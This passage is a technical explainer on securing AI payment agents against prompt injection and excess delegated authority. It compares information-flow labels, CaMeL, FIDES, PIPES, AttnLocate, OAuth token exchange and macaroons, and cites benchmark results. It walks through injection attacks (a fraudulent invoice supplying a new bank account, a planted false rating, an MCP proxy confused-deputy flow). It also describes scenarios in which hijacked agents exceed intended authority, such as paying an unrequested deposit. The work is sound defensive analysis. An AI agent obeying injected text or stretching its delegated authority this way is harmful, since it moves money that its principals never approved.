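Let *L*(*v*) be the set of sources that could have influenced a value *v*. If a program or a model computes *v* from the values *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>n</sub>, then

*L*(*v*) = *L*(*v*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*v*<sub>n</sub>)

For each field *k* of an action *a*, the company lists the permitted sources *P*(*a*, *k*). If *x*<sub>k</sub> is the value in field *k*, the action may go ahead only if

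*L*(*x*<sub>k</sub>) ⊆ *P*(*a*, *k*) for every field *k*

A value inherits the sources of everything that went into it, and a single source that isn't on a field's list of allowed sources blocks the action. The decision to act also counts as a field, since something a model has read may lead it to make a payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses sets of possible writers in this way to protect data from tampering. The simplest version has only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and any untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A second label protects secrets by listing permitted readers. When data is combined, the new list keeps only the readers permitted for every source. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

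Language models make labels harder to track. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that older tools follow values through a computer's memory, while a model may summarise untrusted text or use it to choose its next action. The cautious solution is to assume that everything in a model's context influenced everything it wrote. A summary of an invoice then carries the invoice's label, even if the model rewords the content.

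### The supplier payment with labels

Suppose the manufacturer requires the decision to pay to come from the clerk and the bank account to come from its own supplier record. The amount may come from the invoice, by way of the vendor's reading agent. The €9,400 invoice with the new account then goes through these steps:

1. The invoice arrives, and the software labels it "invoice".
2. The vendor's agent returns a summary. The software labels it "invoice, vendor", because either could have determined what it contains.
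3. The software takes the amount and the account number from the summary, and both inherit its label.
4. Before the payment agent contacts the bank, the software compares each label with the permitted sources.

| Field | Permitted sources | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Clerk | Clerk | Pass |
| Amount | Clerk, invoice, vendor | Invoice, vendor | Pass |
| Bank account | Supplier record | Invoice, vendor | **Fail** |

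The payment stops at step 4. The check doesn't depend on whether the invoice looks suspicious, so a more persuasive fraudster would do no better. The amount passes even though it exceeds the clerk's €5,000 limit. Its label records only where it came from, so the limit needs a separate check.

Looking up the account in the supplier record would not solve the problem, because the agent has to search by the supplier's name, which comes from the invoice. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, a tool's result inherits the labels of whatever the agent gave the tool, so the account on file would be labelled "supplier record, invoice, vendor" and would also fail the company's rule. Applied strictly, that rule would block every payment that starts from an invoice.

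The company therefore needs an exception that allows an invoice to determine which approved supplier is paid, but not to supply the account number. A fraudulent invoice could still cause the company to pay the wrong approved supplier, but not anyone who isn't approved.

### CaMeL

In the table, the decision to pay has only the clerk's label, which is correct only if the model that made the decision hadn't read the invoice or its summary. Willison proposed what he called the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a second reads untrusted data. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) presents CaMeL as a break with attempts to have models police themselves, because it treats the models as untrusted parts of a secure program.

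Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe four main components:

- A *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes a program that calls tools. It never reads untrusted data directly.
- A *quarantined model* reads untrusted data and returns values in a fixed format. It can't call tools.
- An *interpreter* runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may have access to it.
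- *Policy functions*, one for each tool, check those labels before every call.

For the supplier payment, the privileged model might write a program that gets the supplier and amount from the quarantined model, looks up the account on file and calls the payment tool. The invoice can't add a step, because the privileged model writes the program before the quarantined model reads the invoice. Text in the invoice could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong amount.

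There is no proof that CaMeL's labels catch every influence, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps. The first occurs when a secret affects whether a program runs a step that changes a variable. CaMeL labels the variable as secret if the step runs but keeps the old label if it doesn't, even though the unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret. The second gap is that the code that restarts a failed program doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

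The main benchmark for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Garby and colleagues call CaMeL's reported results on it strong. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67% and blame many of the failures on a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks. The lower rate is the relevant one for a company that lets agents make payments, because it would want those checks on.

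Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and propose their own improvements, estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls. Handling ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy function for every tool, and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools. They also note that CaMeL doesn't check the final text it shows the user. If a summary repeats the supplier's request to change its account, the clerk might make the change herself.

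Garby and colleagues' own system shows that strict label checks need not halve the number of completed tasks. They designed a small programming language in which every step of a computation passes labels on. Using proof-checking software, they verified that secret data can't influence results labelled public, and that untrusted data can't influence results labelled trusted, except where the programmer has allowed it. An agent built in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proof doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes, and it can't show that a company has listed the right sources for each field.

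### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before anyone reads the data. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the main model plan as it goes, but hides untrusted data from it:

1. When a tool returns a field less trusted than the model's current context, FIDES stores the field as a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
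3. To learn something about the contents, the main model can question a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable.
4. The main model can also open a variable, but its context then takes on that variable's label.
5. A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or a choice from a list. Such an answer leaves little room for an attacker's instructions, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. The supplier lookup needs this kind of exception, though Costa and colleagues left the feature out of their tests.

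The guarantee for secrets covers data that the system copies or computes from a secret, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

Protection against fraud depends on which fields the policy checks. In several worked examples, Costa and colleagues require only that the decision to call a tool come from trusted data. Under that policy, the main model could pass the new account number to the payment tool without reading it, and the policy engine would allow the payment. FIDES can also check individual fields, and a payment system should use it that way.

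The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that reads everything. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when no attack was under way:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
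| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both agents. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Hiding the data lets the agent finish more work while the checks are on.

Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both have checks, meaning 8 percentage points (about 50% against 42%, averaged over the four groups). The basic agent completed 84% without checks, so with this model the protection prevented about a third of all tasks from being completed. With OpenAI's o1, which handled variables better, FIDES's lead grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably lose fewer tasks to the protection.

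Two choices by the researchers make the count of zero successful attacks look better than a company should expect. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues reclassified as unsuccessful after inspecting them. They also marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will choose.

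In most of the failures the researchers examined, the checks had worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowers the trust level of the agent's context, so the checks block the payment. An agent that pays invoices routinely does much the same thing. FIDES also needs extra model calls, which take time and money, but Costa and colleagues didn't measure how much.

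### Testing the source and testing the task

The user presumably wanted some of the blocked instructions followed. Siu and colleagues explain why a label can't show which ones. In their framework, a system first has to determine which text caused an action and where that text came from. Whether the action serves the user's task is a separate question.

The two tests can give opposite results. In Siu and colleagues' recipe example, the oven temperature serves the task, although its source is unauthenticated. If the cooking agent turns on a microphone in case someone mentions an ingredient, it fails the task test, although no outside text caused this. They count an event as indirect prompt injection only when both tests fail, meaning that an unauthenticated source caused an action that doesn't serve the task.

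The request to pay a new account might not meet that definition, because paying the supplier is the task. The list of permitted sources still blocks the request, because the list covers the account field separately from the payment as a whole.

An attacker can also supply a false fact without giving any instruction. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 writes in its own description tags that the platform has raised its rating to 4.9, and the agent orders from it instead of a rival rated 4.5. The order fits the user's request, so a guard that reviews only the agent's actions approves it.

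PIPES screens each part of a tool's response before the agent reads it. A model checks whether the part contains the kind of information expected there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, restaurants may use tags to describe their food, but not to set platform ratings. For open-ended content such as emails, the expected information depends on why the agent opened them. If it opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from someone else about another subject would fail the check. In the experiments, PIPES removed any part that failed.

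Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 attacks. The attacker could revise each one up to ten times, and could see both the agent's reasoning and the defence's:

| Average over six groups of tasks | No defence | PIPES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% |
| Score on harmless tasks, Gemma 4 31B | 90.6% | 92.5% |
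| Score on harmless tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 86.5% |

These results are impressive, especially since the attacker had more help than attackers usually get. But Gemma both wrote the attacks and did the screening, so a stronger attacker might do better.

PIPES is also a poor fit for the supplier payment. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted. A new account number suits the bank-account field of a supplier's invoice. PIPES might catch it if the agent had already looked up the account on file, but comparing the two numbers directly would be more reliable.

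Labels show which text could have influenced a decision. AttnLocate, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, present, estimates which text actually did. It uses the model's attention weights, numbers that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to what the model writes next:

1. AttnLocate combines the attention weights that link a proposed tool call to the outside text in the context.
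2. A small neural network looks for the pattern typical of an instruction that the model is following, and marks where it starts and ends.
3. AttnLocate finds out who provided the marked text, and flags the call if that provider lacks the authority the call requires.

In symbols, τ is the marked text, ρ(τ) its provider, Π the authority level the company gives that provider and *R*<sub>y</sub> the level that call *y* requires. AttnLocate flags the call when

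Π(ρ(τ)) < *R*<sub>y</sub>

This comparison is closer to an authority check than a label is. But it uses one level for the whole call, so it can't accept a payment's amount from an invoice while rejecting the account from the same invoice.

On two existing collections of attacks, AttnLocate flagged 93.4% of hijacked calls and 6.7% of legitimate ones. It would score a random hijacked call as more suspicious than a random legitimate one about 96% of the time (the area under its detection curve was 0.956). The text it marked had an average overlap of 0.743 with the real instruction, where 1 is a perfect match.

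A false-alarm rate of 6.7% is too high for automatic blocking. If one payment in a thousand were an attack, AttnLocate would raise about 67 false alarms for each attack. Detection fell from 97% on the shortest contexts to 86% on those above 2,048 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words). A payment agent's context can easily be longer than that. Gao and colleagues used small open models because the method needs access to a model's internal calculations. A company that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on the provider to run AttnLocate. The method seems more useful for investigating suspicious payments than for deciding whether a payment should go ahead.

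### Where labels fail

If an agent reads twenty invoices in one context, everything it writes afterwards carries all twenty labels. Soon the policy permits no action, or staff widen it until it permits nearly everything. Using a separate context for each invoice helps, as does hiding data in variables. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that finds which messages mattered to an answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone, so that the new answer needs only those messages' labels.

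Tallam and Miller suggest relaxing the checks for low-risk actions, such as listing calendar events, and keeping full checks for irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. This would make agents more useful.

Labels also disappear when data leaves the software that tracks them. The vendor's reading agent returns plain text, so any labels inside the vendor's system are lost. The manufacturer can attach a cautious label, because it knows that it sent an invoice and that the vendor wrote the reply. But if the vendor has checked the account against a reliable database, that label won't reflect the check. The vendor could sign its own labels and send them with the reply, much as companies can sign delegated permissions, but the signature wouldn't show that the vendor's software had worked out the labels correctly.

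Garby and colleagues' language treats an unlabelled value as trusted and public, which is convenient inside a single program that labels everything arriving from outside. If the same default applied to data passed between companies, a stranger's account number without a label would become trusted data. A payment agent should treat unlabelled text as untrusted, even when it comes from its own company's orchestrator.

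Stored data needs labels that show who wrote it as well as where it is kept. In the earlier example, an agent copied an email address from an invoice into the supplier record, and another agent then emailed that address to confirm a new bank account. FIDES keeps labels on stored data, so the address would still have the invoice's label, and a policy could reject a reply from it as confirmation. If the label showed only "supplier record", the address would look like the company's own data.

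By the same reasoning, though, every account on file probably came from a supplier, so a check of their full history would reject them all. Someone at the company has to verify an account, perhaps by phoning the supplier on a number it already had, and then mark the account as trusted. Garby and colleagues' language has an explicit command for this, *endorse*, so that a reviewer can find every place where untrusted data becomes trusted. But the command doesn't establish who may use it. If the clerk endorses the new account, it will pass later checks on its source, even though nobody gave her authority to change a supplier's bank details.

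## Passing limited authority from one agent or company to the next

The orchestrator's text message didn't include the clerk's €5,000 limit, and a label showing that an account number came from an invoice can't pass that limit to the payment agent either. The company can instead put the limits in a token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of permission.

A typical token lists its issuer, the service meant to accept it (its *audience*), the person whose authority it carries, some permissions and an expiry time. A valid signature shows that the token is genuine and unaltered, but not that the right party is presenting it. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them, so Drift's tokens worked for a thief. A token also doesn't show why its holder is using it.

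### One token for the whole chain

Suppose the clerk logs in and the orchestrator receives a token that lets it read invoices and order payments in her name. The easiest design has the orchestrator pass that token to every agent it calls. *Delegation Without Trust* treats this as common practice.

The vendor's reading agent would then hold a token that can order payments, although it only needs to read. Anyone who broke into the vendor could spend the manufacturer's money. The payment log would also record "clerk" whether the request came from her, the orchestrator or the vendor.

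Tying the token to its holder solves part of this. Under two existing standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, a service accepts a token only from a party that proves it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. But then the orchestrator can't share its token, so each agent needs its own.

### Token exchange, field by field

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, extends OAuth for this purpose. An agent sends its token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and gets back one suited to the next call.

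Say the payment agent has received a token from the orchestrator and needs one for the bank's payment service. Its request has these fields:

| Field | Required? | Content in the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | Marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Yes | The token that carries the clerk's authority |
| `actor_token` | No | The payment agent's own token |
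| `resource` or `audience` | No | The bank's payment service |
| `scope` | No | The permissions the agent wants |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token the agent wants |

Each of the two tokens also needs a field that gives its type. If the server agrees, it returns the new token and usually its lifetime. It must also return the scope if it granted something other than what the agent requested. The new token might contain:

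```
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-token-service",
  "aud": "bank-payment-service",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "payments",
  "exp": "Wednesday 10:05",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

(A real token gives the expiry time as a number of seconds.) The subject, `sub`, is still the clerk. The `act` field names whoever is acting for her now, with earlier actors nested inside it and the earliest one deepest. Another exchange would keep the clerk as the subject and wrap a new `act` around the existing one.

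An authorisation server can follow this standard and still leave the company with a poor record of who acted. If the agent sends no `actor_token`, the new token can only support what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, in which the bank sees the clerk but no sign of an agent. Even if the agent sends one, the server can issue a token that doesn't name both parties.

Under the standard, the bank must also base its decision only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor, because the earlier actors are "informational only". It can't refuse a payment on the grounds that the nested record includes an agent it distrusts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) similarly criticises authorisation software in general for tending to reduce a chain to its most recent caller, which discards the information needed to judge whether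 the chain confers the authority in use.

The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest using the scope and a short lifetime to limit abuse, but leave the decision to each server's policy. An agent can also ask for too much by accident. A request that lists two permissions and two services covers both permissions at both services, so an agent that wants to read the supplier record and order payments at the bank may also be able to change the supplier record.

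The standard offers some control over who may exchange a token. The clerk's token can include a `may_act` field that names the orchestrator as allowed to act for her, and the server can then refuse the vendor. The server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange, since otherwise a thief with one token could exchange it for others.

Two proposals, neither of them a standard yet, would make the chain more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the sequence of actors, which differ partly in how much of the sequence each party discloses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to represent agents that act for people across company boundaries.

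### Narrowing the clerk's authority over three hops

The company has to add the missing rule itself. Let *P<sub>n</sub>* be the set of actions that the token at hop *n* permits. Attenuation requires

*P*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ⊆ *P<sub>n</sub>*

This is Gallo's condition on a causal chain, applied at the moment someone issues a token. For payments, the server can check it field by field. If a token allows at most *m* per payment and *t* in total, to accounts in the set *A*, until time *e*, then a new token (*m*′, *t*′, *A*′, *e*′) is acceptable when

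*m*′ ≤ *m*, *t*′ ≤ *t*, *A*′ ⊆ *A* and *e*′ ≤ *e*

Suppose that three of this week's invoices are in order: €4,200 from supplier A, €3,100 from B and €2,000 from C, or €9,300 together. The tokens for the first payment could look like this:

| | Clerk → orchestrator | Orchestrator → payment agent | Payment agent → bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | €5,000 | €5,000 | €4,200 |
| Total | €12,000 | €9,300 | €4,200 |
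| Accounts on file for | All approved suppliers | A, B and C | A |
| Expires | Friday 17:00 | Wednesday 12:00 | Wednesday 10:05 |

Every row stays the same or shrinks from left to right, so the server can issue all three. Suppose the payment agent then asks for a token to pay the €9,400 invoice into the new account by 10:05. The server compares the request with the middle column. The expiry time is acceptable, but the amount is over both the €5,000 limit and the €9,300 total, and the account isn't on the list, so the server refuses.

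These limits have no effect if the payment agent also keeps its old bank credential, which allows payments of up to €100,000 a day. A hijacked agent would use that credential instead. The company has to take the old credential away from the agent and make the bank, or a payment gateway in front of it, accept only the narrow tokens.

Attenuation also says nothing about several tokens made from the same one. Suppose the orchestrator hires a second payment agent to work faster and gives each agent a total of €12,000. Both tokens obey the rule, but together they allow €24,000. The orchestrator has to divide the total between them, so that

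*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ €12,000

Something also has to count what the agents have spent, because a token doesn't change when its holder uses it. Without a count, the payment agent could present the €4,200 token twice before 10:05. The gateway is well placed to keep the count because every payment passes through it.

### Adding a limit without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server at every hop. This is easy inside one company but awkward for a vendor that has no account with the manufacturer's server. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, let any holder add limits without contacting the server.

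A macaroon starts with an identifier and a secret key *K*, known to the service that will eventually check it. The service computes a keyed checksum (an HMAC), which nobody can produce without the key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Each limit, called a *caveat*, goes into another checksum, with the previous checksum as the key:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "suppliers A, B and C only")

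*s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "at most €4,200, before 10:05")

The orchestrator adds the first caveat and passes on the identifier, the caveat and *s*<sub>1</sub>, but keeps *s*<sub>0</sub> to itself. The payment agent can use *s*<sub>1</sub> to add the second caveat. It can't remove the first one, because that would require *s*<sub>0</sub>, which nobody can compute from *s*<sub>1</sub>. The service then recomputes the checksums from *K* and tests the payment against every caveat.

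The service enforces all of a macaroon's caveats together, so nobody has to compare the new permission with the old one. If an agent adds "at most €50,000" to a macaroon limited to €5,000, the limit is still €5,000. The service does have to reject a request if the macaroon contains a caveat it can't interpret, because ignoring the caveat could remove a limit.

Macaroons also have drawbacks. A service needs the secret key to check one, so the vendor can't tell whether a macaroon it receives is genuine. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this by using public keys. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its limits. *Delegation Without Trust* credits macaroons with tracing authority back to a human grant, but the checksums show which limits someone added, not who added them. A company that needs names has to put them in the caveats or use token exchange.

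Either kind of token needs a precise description of what it allows. An ordinary OAuth scope is a word such as "payments", whose meaning depends on the service. Rich authorization requests, an OAuth standard from 2023 (RFC 9396), replace the word with structured fields. A request to pay supplier A could include the type ("payment"), amount (4,200), currency (euros), payee's name, account number and invoice number. The clerk can see all of these on the consent screen, and the resulting token can be limited to that one transaction.

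### What the agent protocols require

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, forbids sharing a token down the chain. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), from the revision of 28 July, set three rules:

- The agent's software must name the tool server for which it wants a token.
- The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.
- If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token for that service and must not pass on the one it received.

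These rules protect the clerk's token but don't limit her authority. The third requires a separate token, but not a narrower one. A payment tool could check the clerk's €5,000 token correctly, then call the bank with its own token, which allows payments up to €100,000.

A server that stands between agents and an outside service, known as a proxy, creates another problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* classify it as a confused deputy. Suppose a proxy uses one fixed identity at the bank for all of its clients:

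1. The clerk approves the proxy once. The bank's website stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask her again.
2. An attacker registers a program of his own with the proxy and sends the clerk a link that starts a login.
3. The bank recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker's program, which trades it for a token.

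The bank identified both the clerk and the proxy correctly, but the clerk had never consented to the attacker's program. The protocol therefore requires such a proxy to get her consent for each newly registered client before forwarding a request. The July revision also discourages this kind of automatic registration, but the attack still works on proxies that still accept it.

Many servers don't meet these requirements. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says that failure to follow the first two rules above is still widespread among developers. H. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live servers in a 2026 survey cited in *Delegation Without Trust* and found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

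Agent2Agent, the protocol for calls between agents, specifies less. In the versions published in 2025, each agent has a public card that lists the kinds of login it accepts. The caller gets its credentials outside the protocol, and the receiving agent's operator decides what the caller may do. An orchestrator could therefore call a vendor's agent with a token that has narrow permissions or one that grants full access, and both calls would follow the protocol. An April 2026 version of the actor-chain proposal, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, names both protocols as settings where programs exchange tokens in sequence without a standard way to preserve the chain.

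The IETF is also working on guidance for agents in general, known as AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). The draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), explains how to apply existing protocols, including OAuth, and defines no new ones. It treats an agent as a workload, the industry's word for any running program that needs an identity. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's summary of the March version, the draft rejects fixed API keys as agent identity and gives each agent exactly one identifier. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account, gives the reasoning: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." That is mostly fair for identity, but less so for attenuation, which token exchange leaves to local policy.

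Google's AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) instead has the customer sign payment instructions. In the first version, from September 2025, a shopper who is present signs a *cart mandate* for exact goods at an exact price. If she will be away, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand that describes what her agent may buy and until when. A third mandate, sent to the payment network, indicates that an agent took part.

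A mandate from the clerk for "€4,200 to supplier A, invoice 1107" would give the bank much better evidence of her wishes than a token that permits supplier payments in general. But a mandate she signed for €9,400 would be just as genuine, and the bank would need to know the manufacturer's approval limits to tell that she had no right to sign it.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Standard: IETF Proposed Standard |
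| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Standard: IETF Proposed Standard |
| Macaroons | Published research design, not an IETF standard |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | Published specification, authorisation optional |
| Agent2Agent | Published specification |
| AIMS | Draft, adopted by an IETF working group |
| Verifiable actor chains; OAuth actor profile | Proposals by individual authors |
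| AP2 | Industry proposal led by Google |

(A Proposed Standard is a full part of the IETF's standards process, despite the name.)

### Testing what existing tools leave out

*Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August 2026, measures how well popular software keeps an agent within the authority delegated to it, assuming that an attacker completely controls the agent's model. It considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that gains the agent extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

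The study covers three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol's July specification. By default, the three frameworks prevented none of the four threats and met none of the study's eight requirements. The protocol partly prevented the reuse of stolen tokens. The study also rates nine standards and designs, and none of them covers everything:

| Requirement | Model Context Protocol | Token exchange | Macaroons |
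|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a human grant | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Only ever narrow authority | No | Partly | Yes |
| Tie tokens to their holder | Partly | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived tokens | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | Unclear | No | No |
| Withdraw authority promptly | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident record | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Make decisions outside the model | Partly | No | Yes |

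"Unclear" marks entries where two of the study's tables disagree. The researchers based the ratings on their reading of the specifications. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two frameworks. These checks can show that a protection is missing by default, but not how exposed real deployments are, because developers can add their own protections.

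To fill the gaps, the researchers wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a new, narrower token at each hop, ties it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A compromised sub-agent had access to an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 in the test environment when agents shared one broad token. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

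These numbers are less impressive than they look. Random forgeries should fail against any sound checksum. The researchers chose the size of the environment, so the 8,100 figure is arbitrary. They acknowledge that the useful result is that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task, not on the size of the system. The comparison system had no protections, so it was bound to fail on all four threats. A stolen token also worked when the attacker could present the victim's identity, as the researchers expected. They haven't yet tested the broker with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

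The evidence still supports the main claim that a company can't expect these tools to narrow authority unless it adds the mechanism itself. The broker's small size suggests that the checking code is easy to write. Taking broad credentials away from every existing agent and tool is probably harder.

### Keeping delegations in a graph

A token's contents are fixed once it is issued. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, Huawei, June 2026) instead keeps delegations in a live graph. People, agents and documents are points in the graph, and relations such as "Alice delegates to the planning agent" are links between them. When an agent tries to open a document, an engine searches the graph for a chain of links that permits access.

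The framework describes six kinds of delegation: complete, limited in scope, conditional, limited in time, limited in the number of onward hops, and valid only if several people approve. Under its main theorem, if an agent has a permission on some object, then there is a person for whom all of these hold:

1. The person has that permission.
2. A chain of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent.
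3. The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the object.

If the company removes a link, the next check fails, whereas a token may keep working until it expires. The company can also add the graph to its existing access rules without rewriting them. In tests on simulated document-sharing and chat systems with up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, though the average roughly doubled in the larger cases. VotalAI's broker is much faster because it only checks one token in memory, but either delay is small compared with a call to a language model.

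The theorem requires only that *some* person has the permission, and when people share an agent, that may not be the person who made the request. Suppose the clerk and the controller have both delegated to the payment agent, and the clerk asks it to pay the €9,400 invoice. The engine finds that the controller may approve this payment and that a valid chain leads from the controller to the agent, so it allows the payment. The clerk has used the controller's authority, much as Hardy's customer used Tymshare's. Token exchange avoids this because the clerk remains the subject of every token. A company that uses the graph could get the same result by giving the agent a separate identity for each person it serves.

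The graph is also harder to share between companies. Ibrahim and Li assume one central trust domain that all the agents can reach, and neither the manufacturer nor its vendor is likely to let the other edit its access rules. A token can pass between companies without a shared graph. A sensible combination would be a graph inside each company and narrow, short-lived tokens between them.

### When nobody can say which scope is narrower

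The calculation for the supplier payment works because amounts and times can be put in order, and one list of accounts either contains another or doesn't. Even then, two permissions may not be comparable. "Up to €5,000 to any approved supplier" and "up to €8,000 to supplier A" each allow something that the other forbids. The server can still issue a permission for what both allow, which is up to €5,000 to supplier A.

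There is no such calculation for permissions written in ordinary language. Whether "pay routine invoices" is narrower than "pay invoices that don't need the controller" depends on what the company counts as routine, and two managers might disagree. Ibrahim and Li say that attenuation requires an ordering of scopes by meaning, and that each field of business has to supply its own. Structured requests need such an ordering too. RFC 9396 warns that there is no simple way to compare two arbitrary requests, because the meaning of their fields depends on the service.

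This leaves room for *authority drift*, in which agents gradually come to do more in a principal's name than the principal allowed, by steps too small for anyone to object to. Surapani and colleagues mention that sub-agents, with their own prompts, memories and credentials, create opportunities for it. It could happen to the clerk's request through paraphrase alone:

1. The clerk writes, "Pay this week's invoices from approved suppliers."
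2. The orchestrator writes, "Settle what we owe approved suppliers this week."
3. The payment agent plans to "bring the approved suppliers' accounts up to date".

The second version could include a deposit that has no invoice, and the third could include an old bill that the company disputes. Each rewording looks harmless compared with the one before it. Unlike authority laundering, drift starts from a real grant of authority and expands it.

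Macaroons partly avoid the difficulty because the service applies every caveat and never has to rank them. But with a caveat such as "routine invoices only", someone still has to decide whether this invoice is routine. It seems best to translate the clerk's request into amounts, accounts, invoice numbers and times once, at the first hop, and have her confirm the result. Later agents can then add limits but not reword hers. If her original sentence is kept unchanged with the token, a person can check the translation against it afterwards.

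### A granted power and a requested payment

A chain of tokens can be correct at every step and still lead to a payment that nobody wanted. The payment agent's token described earlier allows it to pay suppliers A, B and C up to €9,300 in total until noon on Wednesday. The agent pays A's invoice for €4,200 and B's for €3,100, which leaves €2,000 for C. It then finds a line at the bottom of A's invoice that asks for a €1,900 deposit on next month's order, and pays that too. The amount, total, account and time are all within the token's limits, and the tokens correctly identify the clerk, the orchestrator and the payment agent. The problem shows up only when the agent tries to pay C's €2,000 invoice and has €100 left.

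*Delegation Without Trust* reports that its broker blocks confused deputies, which it defines as cases where an agent has authority but uses it in an unintended way. But the broker checks a call only against the token's limits and has no record of intent, so it can stop only misuse that exceeds those limits. It would allow the deposit. Ibrahim and Li's engine would also allow it, since a valid chain leads from the clerk to the agent.

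Narrower tokens help. If the clerk had approved three invoice numbers and the gateway accepted one payment for each, a deposit without a number would fail. This approach takes her more time, and the protection depends on who fills in the numbers. If an agent that has read A's invoice includes the deposit in a list of twenty items, and the clerk confirms the list without looking closely, the deposit will have a valid token too.

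## Checking authority and approvals at the moment of action

The payment agent's token allows the €1,900 deposit, so something has to compare each payment with the clerk's request before the money leaves. The payment gateway can do this as well as count what the agents spend, as long as no agent can rewrite its rules. For each payment, the gateway should:

1. State the exact action, meaning the amount, payee, account and invoice number that the bank will receive.
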